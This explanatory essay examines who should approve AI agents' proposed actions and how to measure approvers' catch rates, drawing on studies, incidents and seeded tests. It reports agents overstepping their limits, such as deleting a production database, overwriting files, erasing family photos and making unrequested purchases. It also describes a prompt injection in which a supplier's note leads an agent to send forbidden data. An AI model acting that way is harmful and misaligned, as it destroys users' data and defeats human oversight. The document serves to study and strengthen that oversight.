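# Who should approve an AI agent's action: matching the approver's competence to the decision

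## What approving an AI agent's action requires of a person

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending files, rather than only answering questions. A wrong action can destroy data or move money, so many agents stop before certain steps and ask a person for permission. That person is the approver, and approval is their yes or no to the proposed action.

Suppose an office manager at a small firm tells an agent to remove duplicate entries from the customer records. The agent prepares a database command and shows it above two buttons, Approve and Reject:

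`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT MIN(id) FROM customers GROUP BY email)`

The command keeps one record for each email address and deletes the rest. It also treats all customers with no email address as copies of one person and deletes all but one of them. A database administrator could spot this in a minute, but the office manager cannot and still has to press one of the buttons. The administrator is a domain specialist, someone trained and practiced in the action's field. The office manager is a non-expert, someone without that training, as a surgeon would also be here, however able in other fields.

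Of 21 agent systems examined that were in commercial or public use as of April 2026, 15 prompt for approval while the agent works (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*). Google's Gemini CLI, for example, displays the command or file change and waits for the user to type Y or n (Osmani, *Gemini CLI Tips and Tricks*). Not everyone who answers these prompts is a programmer. Dartmouth's guide for the university's users, *Claude Cowork Safety and Best Practices*, recommends manual approval for sensitive work.

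People now see fewer of these prompts in some products. Anthropic made an automated check the default for many users of its coding agent, Claude Code, in August 2026, and announced the same for most of its Claude apps in October, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Claude Code still prompts the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The remaining prompts are therefore likely to be harder than the average prompt used to be.

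An approval step is what *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a gate, meaning that the action happens only if a person approves it. With a veto, the action goes ahead unless someone intervenes. Some systems have neither. Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* describes an agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The customer blamed a hosting service that allowed the deletion without confirmation, though the host later restored the data. A gate would at least have given someone the chance to refuse. Baum and Laux add that the person in that position also needs the capacity, information and authority to use it.

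### Five requirements

An approver needs knowledge of the domain, information about the particular action, attention, authority to refuse, and independence from whoever proposed the action. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar list: causal power, "epistemic access" (knowing enough about the situation), self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Epistemic access covers both domain knowledge and information about the action. Separating the two helps when designing an approval step, because a better request screen can supply missing information, while missing knowledge requires long training or a different approver.

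**Knowledge of the domain.** The office manager lacks only this. The manager can see the full command, has the afternoon free, would have the owner's backing for a refusal, and gains nothing by saying yes. Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* describes a similar real case from July 2025, in which Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who says he is not a developer, asked Google's agent to move some files. By his account in the AI Incident Database's *Gemini CLI* entry, the agent failed to create the destination folder but carried on as if it existed, and the move commands overwrote all but one file. On some systems, moving a file to a folder that does not exist renames the file to the folder's name, so each file moved replaces the last. If Gupta approved those moves one by one, he would have needed to know this to see any danger in them.

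**An approver needs information about the specific action**, as well as knowledge of the tool. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that Alexey Grigorev understands Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases, well enough to teach it. Terraform keeps a list, called a state file, of everything it manages. In February 2026 Grigorev's list was still on his old computer, so when Claude Code ran Terraform on the new one, it started building duplicates of servers that already existed. He told the agent to delete the duplicates and meanwhile copied the old list across. The agent then announced that it would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the current list. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that this "looked logical", and he let it run. He had not noticed that the agent had replaced the new list with the old one.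 The command wiped out a live course platform with two and a half years of student work, and Amazon's support staff needed a day to recover the database. Grigorev could stop the command, but the agent did not need his approval to run it. If it had, a prompt that showed only `terraform destroy` would still not have told him that the list had changed.

People also lack information when they approve a description of an action instead of the action itself. According to NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack*, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov gave an agent permission to delete "temporary office files" from his wife's computer, and it deleted more than 15,000 family photos, which he later recovered with Apple's help. Specialists can lack information too. The database administrator may not know that half of the firm's older customers never gave an email address, while the office manager may know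 this. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that only the user knows what the user wanted.

Approving an agent's actions requires attention, which people can lose when they have too much or too little to do. Wang and colleagues note that a programmer who asks an agent to reorganize the code that handles logins can receive dozens of prompts for that one task, and that people in that position turn into "OK-button machines". If the fortieth prompt would delete the wrong folder, the programmer might approve it, even though they would have caught the mistake had it been the only prompt. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles on which so little happens that anyone's mind would wander.

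An approver needs the authority to refuse an action. A payments clerk may see that an agent is about to send money to the wrong account and reject the payment, but if the software passes rejected payments to a supervisor who releases them all, the money still goes out. Sterz and colleagues call choices like the clerk's "pseudo-options". They also describe a milder version, in which staff who must file a report after every override stop overriding when they expect to have trouble explaining the decision. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) consider it especially dangerous to give people responsibility for preventing harm without the means to prevent it, because from outside it looks like human control.

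**Independence from the proposer.** A judge assessing whether a defendant will reoffend has the training, case file, time and power to decide, but seeing a computer's risk score first anchors the judge's assessment. According to Sterz and colleagues, people then notice the facts that fit the score and overlook others. An approver's own interests can have a similar effect. A personnel manager who must check a hiring tool for unfairness, and must also invite only the strongest candidates, has a reason to leave the tool's ranking unchanged. One remedy Sterz and colleagues discuss is to show people the AI's output only after they have formed their own view.

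Anthropic's engineers applied the same idea to the automated check in Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that they remove the agent's own explanations before the checker reads the record, so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to make a bad decision. They also remove the results of the agent's searches and commands. In their tests, the checker performed worse when they left this material in. But hiding material to protect an approver's independence may also withhold useful information. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the checker cannot determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

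### Formal and real authority

The office manager has the right to decide but no control over what happens. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over the decision real authority. In their economic model of the firm, a subordinate proposes a project and a superior may overrule the proposal. A superior who knows what each project would bring picks the best one. Without that knowledge, the superior might replace the proposal with something worse, and so does better to accept it as long as the two parties' interests overlap to some degree. The subordinate then has real authority without formal authority.

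The superior's expected gain shows why. Let E be the probability that the superior is informed and e the probability that the subordinate is. Let G be the gain from the superior's preferred project, and α the fraction of G that the superior can expect from the subordinate's preferred project. Before subtracting the cost of becoming informed, the superior expects

E·G + (1 − E)·e·α·G

If E is zero, only e·α·G is left, so the result depends on how well informed the subordinate is and how closely the subordinate's aims match the superior's. Therefore, if an approver cannot judge any of an agent's proposals, the outcome is as good as the agent, and the approval step does not improve it.

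That conclusion assumes that the superior would rather have any serious proposal than none, which is often false for AI agents. Aghion and Tirole mention in a note that if one of the possible projects would do real harm, an uninformed superior can withhold approval until the subordinate produces evidence that rules that project out. The evidence must be "hard", meaning that the superior can verify it. For example, the office manager could require a list, taken directly from the database, of the customers that the command would delete, because the manager can check such a list against memory but can't check the agent's assurance that the command is safe that way.

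In the model, people who have the knowledge can also lose real authority when they are overloaded or the decision is urgent. In one of its examples, outside members of a thesis jury usually have to accept the thesis if they get involved only once it is finished. An approver who first hears of a project when the agent asks to release the completed work is in much the same position.

Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power over it, sufficient knowledge and self-control. By that test, the office manager is not morally responsible for the lost customers, even though the log shows who pressed Approve. If the manager should have declined to approve commands nobody had taught them to read, the fault lies in accepting the role, and probably also in assigning it. Legal responsibility may differ.

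### Measuring an approver

An approver's catch rate is the share of bad actions they refuse, and their false-rejection rate is the share of good actions they refuse. A designer needs both rates to judge how well an approver separates good actions from bad ones, since a person who refuses everything has a perfect catch rate. Anthropic reports its checker's false-negative rate, which is one minus the catch rate, and its false-positive rate, which is the same as the false-rejection rate.

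The share of requests that people approve is much easier to collect, but it is a poor measure of how often they refuse bad actions or good ones. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Suppose that one action in a hundred is bad. An approver who refuses every bad action and 2% of the good ones will approve about 97% of requests, and so will one who refuses 15% of the bad actions and 3% of the good ones. Telling these two approvers apart requires testing them on actions already known to be bad. Anthropic ran such a test, in which paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands.

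Deference, automation bias and approval fatigue can all lower catch rates. Deference is accepting the AI's answer because the AI gave it. It can be reasonable, such as when the AI is usually right and the approver has no better basis for deciding, but it catches no errors. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. Sterz and colleagues observe that reliable systems make it more likely, because it is rational to turn to other work while nothing goes wrong. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention from answering many approval requests. The right remedy depends on the cause. A break may restore a tired programmer's attention, but it will not help the office manager, who was deferring from the first prompt.

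### The value of one approval step

Whether an approval step is worth having depends on these rates and on what is at stake. The expected value of one request is

V = p·c·H − (1 − p)·f·B − R

Here p is the share of proposed actions that are bad, c the catch rate, H the harm avoided by stopping a bad action, f the false-rejection rate, B the loss from blocking a good action, and R the resources the review uses, mostly the approver's time.

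As an invented example, suppose 1% of actions are bad and each bad action does $10,000 of harm. The approver catches 15% of the bad actions and wrongly refuses 3% of the good ones. Each wrong refusal costs $50, and each review costs $2. Review then avoids 0.01 × 0.15 × $10,000 = $15.00 of harm per request, while wrong refusals cost 0.99 × 0.03 × $50, or about $1.50. Subtracting that and the $2 for the review gives a net value, V, of about $11.50 per request.

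So even a weak approver can be worth the money when the possible harm is large. With these figures, approval pays for itself if the approver catches more than about 3.5% of bad actions. It does not make the agent safe, because the 85% of bad actions that get through still cost an average of $85 per request. If the harm were $1,000 instead of $10,000, the same approver would cost the firm about $2 more per request than they saved.

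The formula also gives a value for approval by someone with formal authority but no real authority. An office manager who approves everything stops neither bad actions nor good ones, so V is −$2, the cost of the manager's time. A manager who refuses 3% of requests at random, out of general unease, stops good and bad actions at the same rate, and V is about −$0.50.

The calculation assumes that a refusal stops the action, which was not true for the payments clerk. It also treats the catch rate as fixed, although fatigue lowers it over a session, and it leaves out how the approval step changes other people's behavior. If a firm stops testing its backups because "someone approves every command", each missed action causes more harm, and the approval step may do more harm than good.

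## Breaking an action into the questions an approver must answer

An approval prompt usually asks one thing: may the agent do this? Answering takes several separate judgments, and few people can make all of them. A designer should therefore work out what there is to judge before choosing who should judge it. For most actions there are four questions:

- Is this what the user wanted?
- What will it change?
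- Is it technically right?
- Is the risk acceptable under the rules?

The person who made the request can usually say whether an action is what they wanted, and often nobody else can. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model could not fill some of the gaps in a request. For example, whether an agent may delete all the temporary files in a project depends on how the user works. They also cite experiments in which agents that could ask the user clarifying questions succeeded at their tasks up to 74% more often than agents that could not.

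What an action will change is a question of fact, and software can often answer it better than a person. A database can count the rows that a command would delete, and a trial run on a copy can reveal side effects. It also matters where the action runs, because a deletion that is harmless on a test copy can destroy live data. Wang and colleagues trace the loss of a live database in July 2025 to a configuration that let Replit's coding agent write to live data during development.

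A domain specialist should judge whether an action is technically right, because the answer depends on things that appear in neither the request nor a list of changes, such as how the system behaves under load or whether a safer method exists.

The question about risk has two parts. Someone who knows the rules must say what they allow, and someone with authority over the system or the data must accept the remaining risk. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)*, which sets out US government requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use, requires providers to analyze the security and privacy impact of a change before making it. For some classes of service, the body that oversees changes must also include security and privacy representatives, who need not be able to write the change themselves.

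It usually makes sense to establish an action's effects before asking the requester whether they want it. The office manager with the duplicate customers could not say whether they wanted the command until they learned that it also deleted customers without an email address. A specialist also shouldn't have to spend time on an action that the requester does not want.

### A migration that deletes old customer records

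A migration is a scripted change to a database. Suppose the head of sales at an online shop asks an agent to clear out customers who have been inactive for five years, and the agent proposes a migration with this command:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_login < NOW() - INTERVAL '5 years'`

A trial run on a copy of the database deletes 41,000 customers and 96,000 orders. The command does not mention orders, but someone set up the database years ago so that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's orders. The firm can now put different questions to three people.

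| Person | Questions | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
| Head of sales (the requester) | Did you mean customers who have stopped logging in, or customers who have stopped buying? Should their orders go too? | A sample of the customers with their last purchases, and the number of orders |
| Database engineer | Will this slow down the live shop? Can we get the records back? | The full migration, the structure of the tables, the trial run and the state of the backups |
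| Privacy lawyer | Do we have to keep any of these records? Do we have to delete any? | The kinds of data, the countries involved, the firm's retention policy and any open disputes |

The head of sales sees at once that the sample includes people who order by phone. They have not logged in for years, but some of them bought something last month. The engineer would have no reason to know this, and could have approved a technically flawless migration that deleted good customers' records.

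The engineer notices that the orders table has no index (a lookup list) for customer numbers. The database would have to search the whole table for each customer it deletes, which could slow the shop for hours. The engineer asks to add an index and delete the customers in small batches.

The lawyer has to determine which data the firm must keep and which it must delete. Tax law may oblige the firm to keep invoices for years, while European data protection law forbids it to keep personal data for longer than it needs them. Suppose the lawyer concludes that the firm must keep the orders but has no grounds to keep old phone numbers and birth dates. The agent then has to write a new migration that erases those fields instead of whole records, and the engineer's answer about the old migration does not apply to the new one.

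Some questions remain that none of the three can settle alone, such as how long to keep the backup. It would let the engineer undo a mistake, but it is also a copy of data that the lawyer wants deleted. Whoever is responsible for the firm's customer data has to make that decision.

Software companies already divide up changes in this way. At GitLab, which makes tools for programmers, the *Database Reviewer Guidelines* require a specialist to review any application update that touches the database. The company also gives its developers copies of the live database to test on. Its *Code Review Guidelines* require a product designer to approve changes that users will see, and a member of the legal department to approve a new JavaScript library if the company has not yet cleared its license. GitLab has also told developers to make database migrations reversible or explain how to roll them back.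 Rolling back a deletion requires a backup, because no script can recreate the deleted data.

Software can detect most of these triggers in the change itself. The need for a privacy lawyer is harder to detect, because a command that deletes customer records looks much like one that deletes discontinued paint colors. The firm would need to maintain a list of the tables that contain personal data.

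### Separate approvals at Google

Google describes a long-running version of this division in a book chapter on how it reviews code. Almost every change to the company's code needs three approvals. Another engineer, often a teammate, confirms that the code is understandable and does what its author claims. An owner of that part of the code confirms that the change belongs there. An engineer with "readability" in the programming language confirms that the code follows its style and best practices. Engineers earn readability through training, separately for each language.

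The approvals address different questions. The teammate checks the details, perhaps over several days. The owner then asks whether the code will be hard to maintain and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Before anyone reviews the code, Google has usually decided in a separate design review whether it wants the new project at all.

Separating the questions adds less work than it might seem to, because one qualified person can often answer several. An author who owns the code and has readability in its language supplies those two approvals and needs only one other engineer to review the change. An intern with neither can submit the same change but needs an owner with readability to approve it. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) examined about 9 million changes made at Google between January 2014 and July 2016, and fewer than 25% had more than one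 reviewer. Google's review tool suggests the smallest set of people who can give the missing approvals.

None of this shows how many bad changes the reviewers catch. When Sadowski and colleagues surveyed 44 engineers about a recent change, only two said a reviewer's comment had found a bug. Google values review more for keeping code understandable than for finding errors.

The arrangement also relies on a human author, who often supplies two of the approvals and can answer a reviewer's questions. If an agent writes the change, a person has to supply those approvals instead. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, suggests that reviewers treat AI-written code differently. Respondents said they were more likely to withhold approval of it when they remained uncertain, and that they wanted a clear statement of which person was responsible for it, though they may act differently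 in practice.

Google's chapter covers changes that conventional software generates. Reviewers with approval rights over the whole codebase handle the low-risk changes, and engineers with local knowledge may review the risky ones. Google asks those engineers to comment only on problems specific to their own code, because others have already reviewed the process that produces the changes. Limiting the review this way is less safe with an AI agent. A conventional tool applies much the same edit everywhere, but an agent may write each change differently, so reviewing the agent gives less assurance about its next change.

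### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

Choosing the right approver does not help if the approval prompt leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. User review was a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the problem was automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports belong to both groups.

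In one example, a user asks OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace a word in a file. The approval prompt shows a line of code that checks whether the file exists, makes the edit and searches for the result. It also gives the user the option not to be asked about that editing command again. The code changes "hello" to "replaced" in one file, and almost anyone could judge that change if the prompt showed it.

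Short commands can hide even more. For example, `python3 setup.py` runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. An experienced programmer who sees only the command does not know what they are approving either, so sending this prompt to a specialist would help only if the specialist also opened the file.

The counts do not measure how often approval fails, because they come from reports that people chose to publish, and someone who refuses a bad command has little reason to write about it. Only 158 of the 290 reports describe confirmed harm. The rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses not yet shown to cause damage.

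Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. The user can then review a list of the files that the agent added, changed, renamed or deleted, instead of having to predict what a command will do. The list helps agents too. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so it was up to the user to reject them. YoloFS cannot undo the exposure once an agent has read a password, so it also lets users block access to sensitive files, or allow or refuse access when the agent tries to open them.

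### An experiment with four approval screens

Some actions look harmless unless the approver knows what came before. Suppose a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, but the file contains data the user said not to send.

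Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how the approval screen affects decisions about such requests. They assigned 80 volunteers evenly to four screens. Each person decided on six legitimate and six unsafe requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| Screen | What it showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
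|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact action | The description plus details such as the file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Full log | The exact action, the user's original restriction and all earlier steps in order of time | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Consequence screen | The same facts as the full log, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated in one place | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

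The catch rate rose from 45% with the conventional prompt to 76% with the consequence screen, while the false-rejection rate rose from 8% to 14%. Most of the improvement in the catch rate came from giving people more facts. Out of 120 unsafe requests per screen, people approved 27 fewer with the full log than with the conventional prompt, and another 10 fewer with the consequence screen. The consequence screen's advantage over the log is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

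The increase in wrong refusals can matter when the stakes are low. In the earlier cost example, where a bad action does $10,000 of harm, replacing the conventional prompt with the consequence screen would prevent about $31 more harm per request and add about $3 in costs from wrong refusals. If a bad action did only $1,000 of harm, the two amounts would almost cancel out, before counting the extra 17 seconds of the approver's time.

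This calculation uses rates from an experiment in which half the requests were unsafe. People who rarely see an unsafe request will probably check less carefully. The participants were also unpaid volunteers from social media, so a firm should measure how its own approvers perform before relying on these numbers.

The consequence screen did not help with unsafe requests that depended on a chain of earlier steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with the screen and 7 of 30 with the log. The groups are small, but Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files, and that a diagram might work better.

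### How much knowledge a better display can replace

Participants in this experiment needed little specialist knowledge because they compared an action with a plainly worded restriction in familiar settings such as email, shared documents and purchasing. The results therefore mostly concern judgments about what the user wanted and what the action would change. They do not show that a better screen would let a non-expert judge whether a migration is technically correct.

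An approver needs less knowledge when a display turns a technical question into one about what the user wants. Anuraag Gupta, the product manager whose files an agent overwrote, may not have understood the move commands, but he would have understood a notice that only one file would be left. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3% of single permission requests, perhaps partly because they can compare a plan with what they had in mind.

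A list of effects helps less when the effects need interpretation. One of the sample lists from Zhong and colleagues includes a new line in a file called `authorized_keys`. The list is accurate, but an approver who doesn't know that this file controls who can log in to the computer will not realize that the new line lets an attacker in. A display could explain this, but only if a specialist had anticipated it.

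A good display generally reuses specialists' earlier decisions about which facts matter. The trial run of the migration reports deleted orders because someone knew that deletions can spread from one table to another. For common actions, this spreads a specialist's knowledge with little effort. For an unusual action, nobody may have thought to display the crucial fact, and a non-expert is unlikely to notice that it is missing. The head of sales could study a perfect list of deleted customers and orders without learning that the missing index would slow the shop or that tax law protects the invoices.

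The facts on the screen can also be wrong or incomplete. The statements about consequences were correct in the experiment, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the software meant to produce them, it flagged 107 of 120 forbidden actions, missed seven and reported too little evidence to decide on six. With part of the record missing, it flagged 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the record was complete. Whether people would notice a wrong statement is still untested. Hossain and colleagues also cite a study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which an interface helped people find an agent's errors faster but increased their false confidence.

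Some displays add an AI's opinion to the recorded facts. A team at Google Cloud attaches an AI-written guide to each code change, describing what it does, what it might break and how risky it is. A reviewer who reads code can check the description against the change. Checking the risk assessment takes much of the knowledge needed to write one, so a non-expert who relies on it is deferring to the AI.

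## Testing whether approvers catch harmful agent actions

A seeded test measures an approver's catch rate by hiding a few known bad actions among ordinary requests.

### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic published the results of such a test in August 2026, when it made automatic checks the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not that it was recording how they answered permission prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

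The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%). The classifier that runs Claude Code's automatic checks blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that a tester approved. Testers refused only six that the classifier allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than the same people as they tire. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers each figure is based on.

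Anthropic's usage data are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of prompts and reject 39% of plans, but rejecting a plan may only mean asking for a different one. The 97% also excludes prompts that users have turned off. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts off. If users mostly exempt routine commands, the prompts they still approve so often are for less routine ones.

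Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic checking. This comparison is limited because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

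### What the low catch rate can and cannot tell a designer

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supported a decision it was announcing at the same time. The programmer Simon Willison agreed on *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026) that constant prompts make people careless, but noted that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that automatic checking protects against malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

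The classifier did less well in other tests. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 overreaching actions from real sessions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an early version on deliberately ambiguous requests and found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the classifier did not check some file edits.

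The August test also gives no false-rejection rate for the testers or the classifier. Anthropic's earlier evaluation found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, but there is no matching figure for the testers.

The testers were not working on their own projects. Someone who knows that a test environment contains nothing valuable has little reason to refuse a command, and may mainly want to finish the session. A person working on their own project has more to lose and knows more about what should be there, so they would probably catch more than 13.6%, but the study does not show how much more.

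Fatigue might explain why the catch rate fell during the session, but not why testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands near the beginning. Some testers may not have known what the command would do, and others may have known how to read it but clicked Approve without reading. The published design can't distinguish these explanations because the vendor recorded only whether each tester approved the command. It would have helped to ask the testers afterward what the command would have done.

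Hossain and colleagues tested comprehension in their experiment with four approval screens. Participants scored 57% with the conventional prompt and 82% with the consequence screen, and the share of unsafe requests they caught rose with comprehension. Only the screen differed between the groups, so missing information probably caused some of the unsafe approvals in this experiment. Even with the conventional prompt, participants caught a far larger share of unsafe requests than Anthropic's testers did, but they also encountered them far more often.

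People with technical training are not always better at noticing deceptive agent behavior. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a study of 303 people, found that technical experts noticed it less often than other participants in some scenarios.

Despite these results, Anthropic kept its advice that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its earlier evaluation, it called the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who already checks every action carefully. The advice makes sense if people reviewing a few important changes to their own systems are much better at catching harmful actions than testers clicking through routine prompts. That is plausible, especially if an automatic check handles the routine requests first, but the August study did not test it. A firm that follows the advice should therefore measure how well its own reviewers catch harmful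 actions.

### Unwanted actions that people understood and approved

People also approve overreaching actions that take no expertise to understand. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. Eleven were part of the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet and reading private messages.

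One group of participants approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow," "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

| Who decided | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Overreaching actions approved when the participant was asked |
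|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40% |
| An AI model, then the participant | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46% |
| The participant's own rules, then the participant | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 67% |

The rules gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the share of overreaching actions they blocked was 20 percentage points lower than when every action required approval (95% interval, 8 to 32 points). Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them. Of the 148 overreaching actions carried out under the rules, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 went ahead automatically because a rule allowed them.

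Yan's experiment does not show why people who wrote rules approved more of what they were asked about. They may have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the danger. They were also asked only about the kinds of action they had marked "ask," so their decisions are not fully comparable with those of the other groups. Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control.

Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. All 31 people whose rules gave them the choice let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Other approvals are harder to defend. When people with rules had to decide on a type of action they had said before the session the assistant should never take, they approved it in 24 of 56 cases. But they may have changed their minds, and no real money or messages were at stake. An action outside the request is not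 automatically bad, so a seeded test should use actions that the approver could agree afterward were wrong.

### Why asking approvers about their habits is not enough

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao et al., October 2026) reports on 18 interviews and a survey of 115 software practitioners. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring." Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, described reading nothing and only testing whether the result ran.

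In the survey, 77% of practitioners said they took more care when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 64% when a request was unexpected. This is a sensible use of limited attention, but it leaves them exposed to harmful requests that look routine and fit the task, such as the report for the auditor that secretly contained the full invoice data. A firm that tests its approvers only with alarming commands will probably overestimate how often they catch requests like that one.

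Developers who carefully review agents' code may still approve agents' actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems involving agents were more likely to approve without close review (70%) than those who did not (43%). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more actions.

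Records of what people did avoid the weaknesses of self-reports, but they still lack actions known to be bad. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. On average, they approved 30% of the changes in the earlier half of their reviews and 37% in the later half. They also wrote 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient about everything. This looks like declining attention, but the coding agents received updates during the same months, and approving more of their code was reasonable if it had improved. The study had no direct measure of the code's quality, which a seeded test would have supplied for at least some of the changes.

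### How to run a seeded test

Airports already run seeded tests on baggage screeners. Software adds images of guns, knives or bombs to some X-ray pictures and records how many the screeners find. As Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, European rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work. At the airport they studied, screeners found 88% of the added threats. Looking for threats is a screener's whole job, whereas most people who approve an agent's actions are trying to get something else done.

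A firm could test the approvers of an agent's actions in six steps.

1. **Collect realistic errors from the approver's field.** The best sources are the firm's own incidents and near misses. Anthropic, for example, keeps a log of its agents' mistakes. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate versions of a project's code), and the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. Include errors that look routine.
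2. **Ask at least two specialists to judge each action independently, and drop the ones they disagree on.** When reviewers labeled 125 agent actions as risky or not for Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, their agreement score was 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is full agreement. An approver should not fail a test over an action that specialists would argue about.
3. **Give each bad action a good twin.** *Shall We Approve?* (2026) uses pairs of tasks with the same request and the same command, which does harm in one workspace and none in the other. The AI approvers that judged only the text blocked both. A person who refuses both twins is also reacting to the wording and has not understood the action.
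4. **Hide the seeds in ordinary work.** Place them at random, some early in a session and some late, and keep them rare. Make sure that nothing happens if the approver says yes. The files and records behind a seed must match it, because a careful approver will open them. Tell approvers that the firm runs such tests, but not when.
5. **Count catches and false rejections**, and record the reason for each refusal. If someone refuses a bad payment because they dislike the supplier, the payment stops, but the refusal says little about the next one.
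6. **Show the missed actions again later, without time pressure and mixed with good ones.** If the approver now refuses them for the right reason, the problem was probably attention. If the approver still sees nothing wrong, show the effects in plain words. A correct refusal then points to missing information, and another approval to missing knowledge.

The last step tells the firm whether to reduce the number of prompts, improve the screen, or train or replace the approver.

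The errors planted in a test have to come from the approver's field, because general tests of alertness do not show whether someone can recognize a wrong dose or an outdated court ruling. In each of these invented examples, the approver would need to know or look up a fact to spot the error.

| Field | Bad action | Good twin |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | Remove duplicate customers by email address, when some customers have no email address | The same command, when every customer has one |
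| Finance | Pay a supplier's invoice to a bank account that someone changed yesterday without confirmation | Pay the same invoice to the account the supplier has used for years |
| Medicine | Renew a standard dose for a patient whose latest blood test shows failing kidneys | Renew the same dose for a patient with healthy kidneys |
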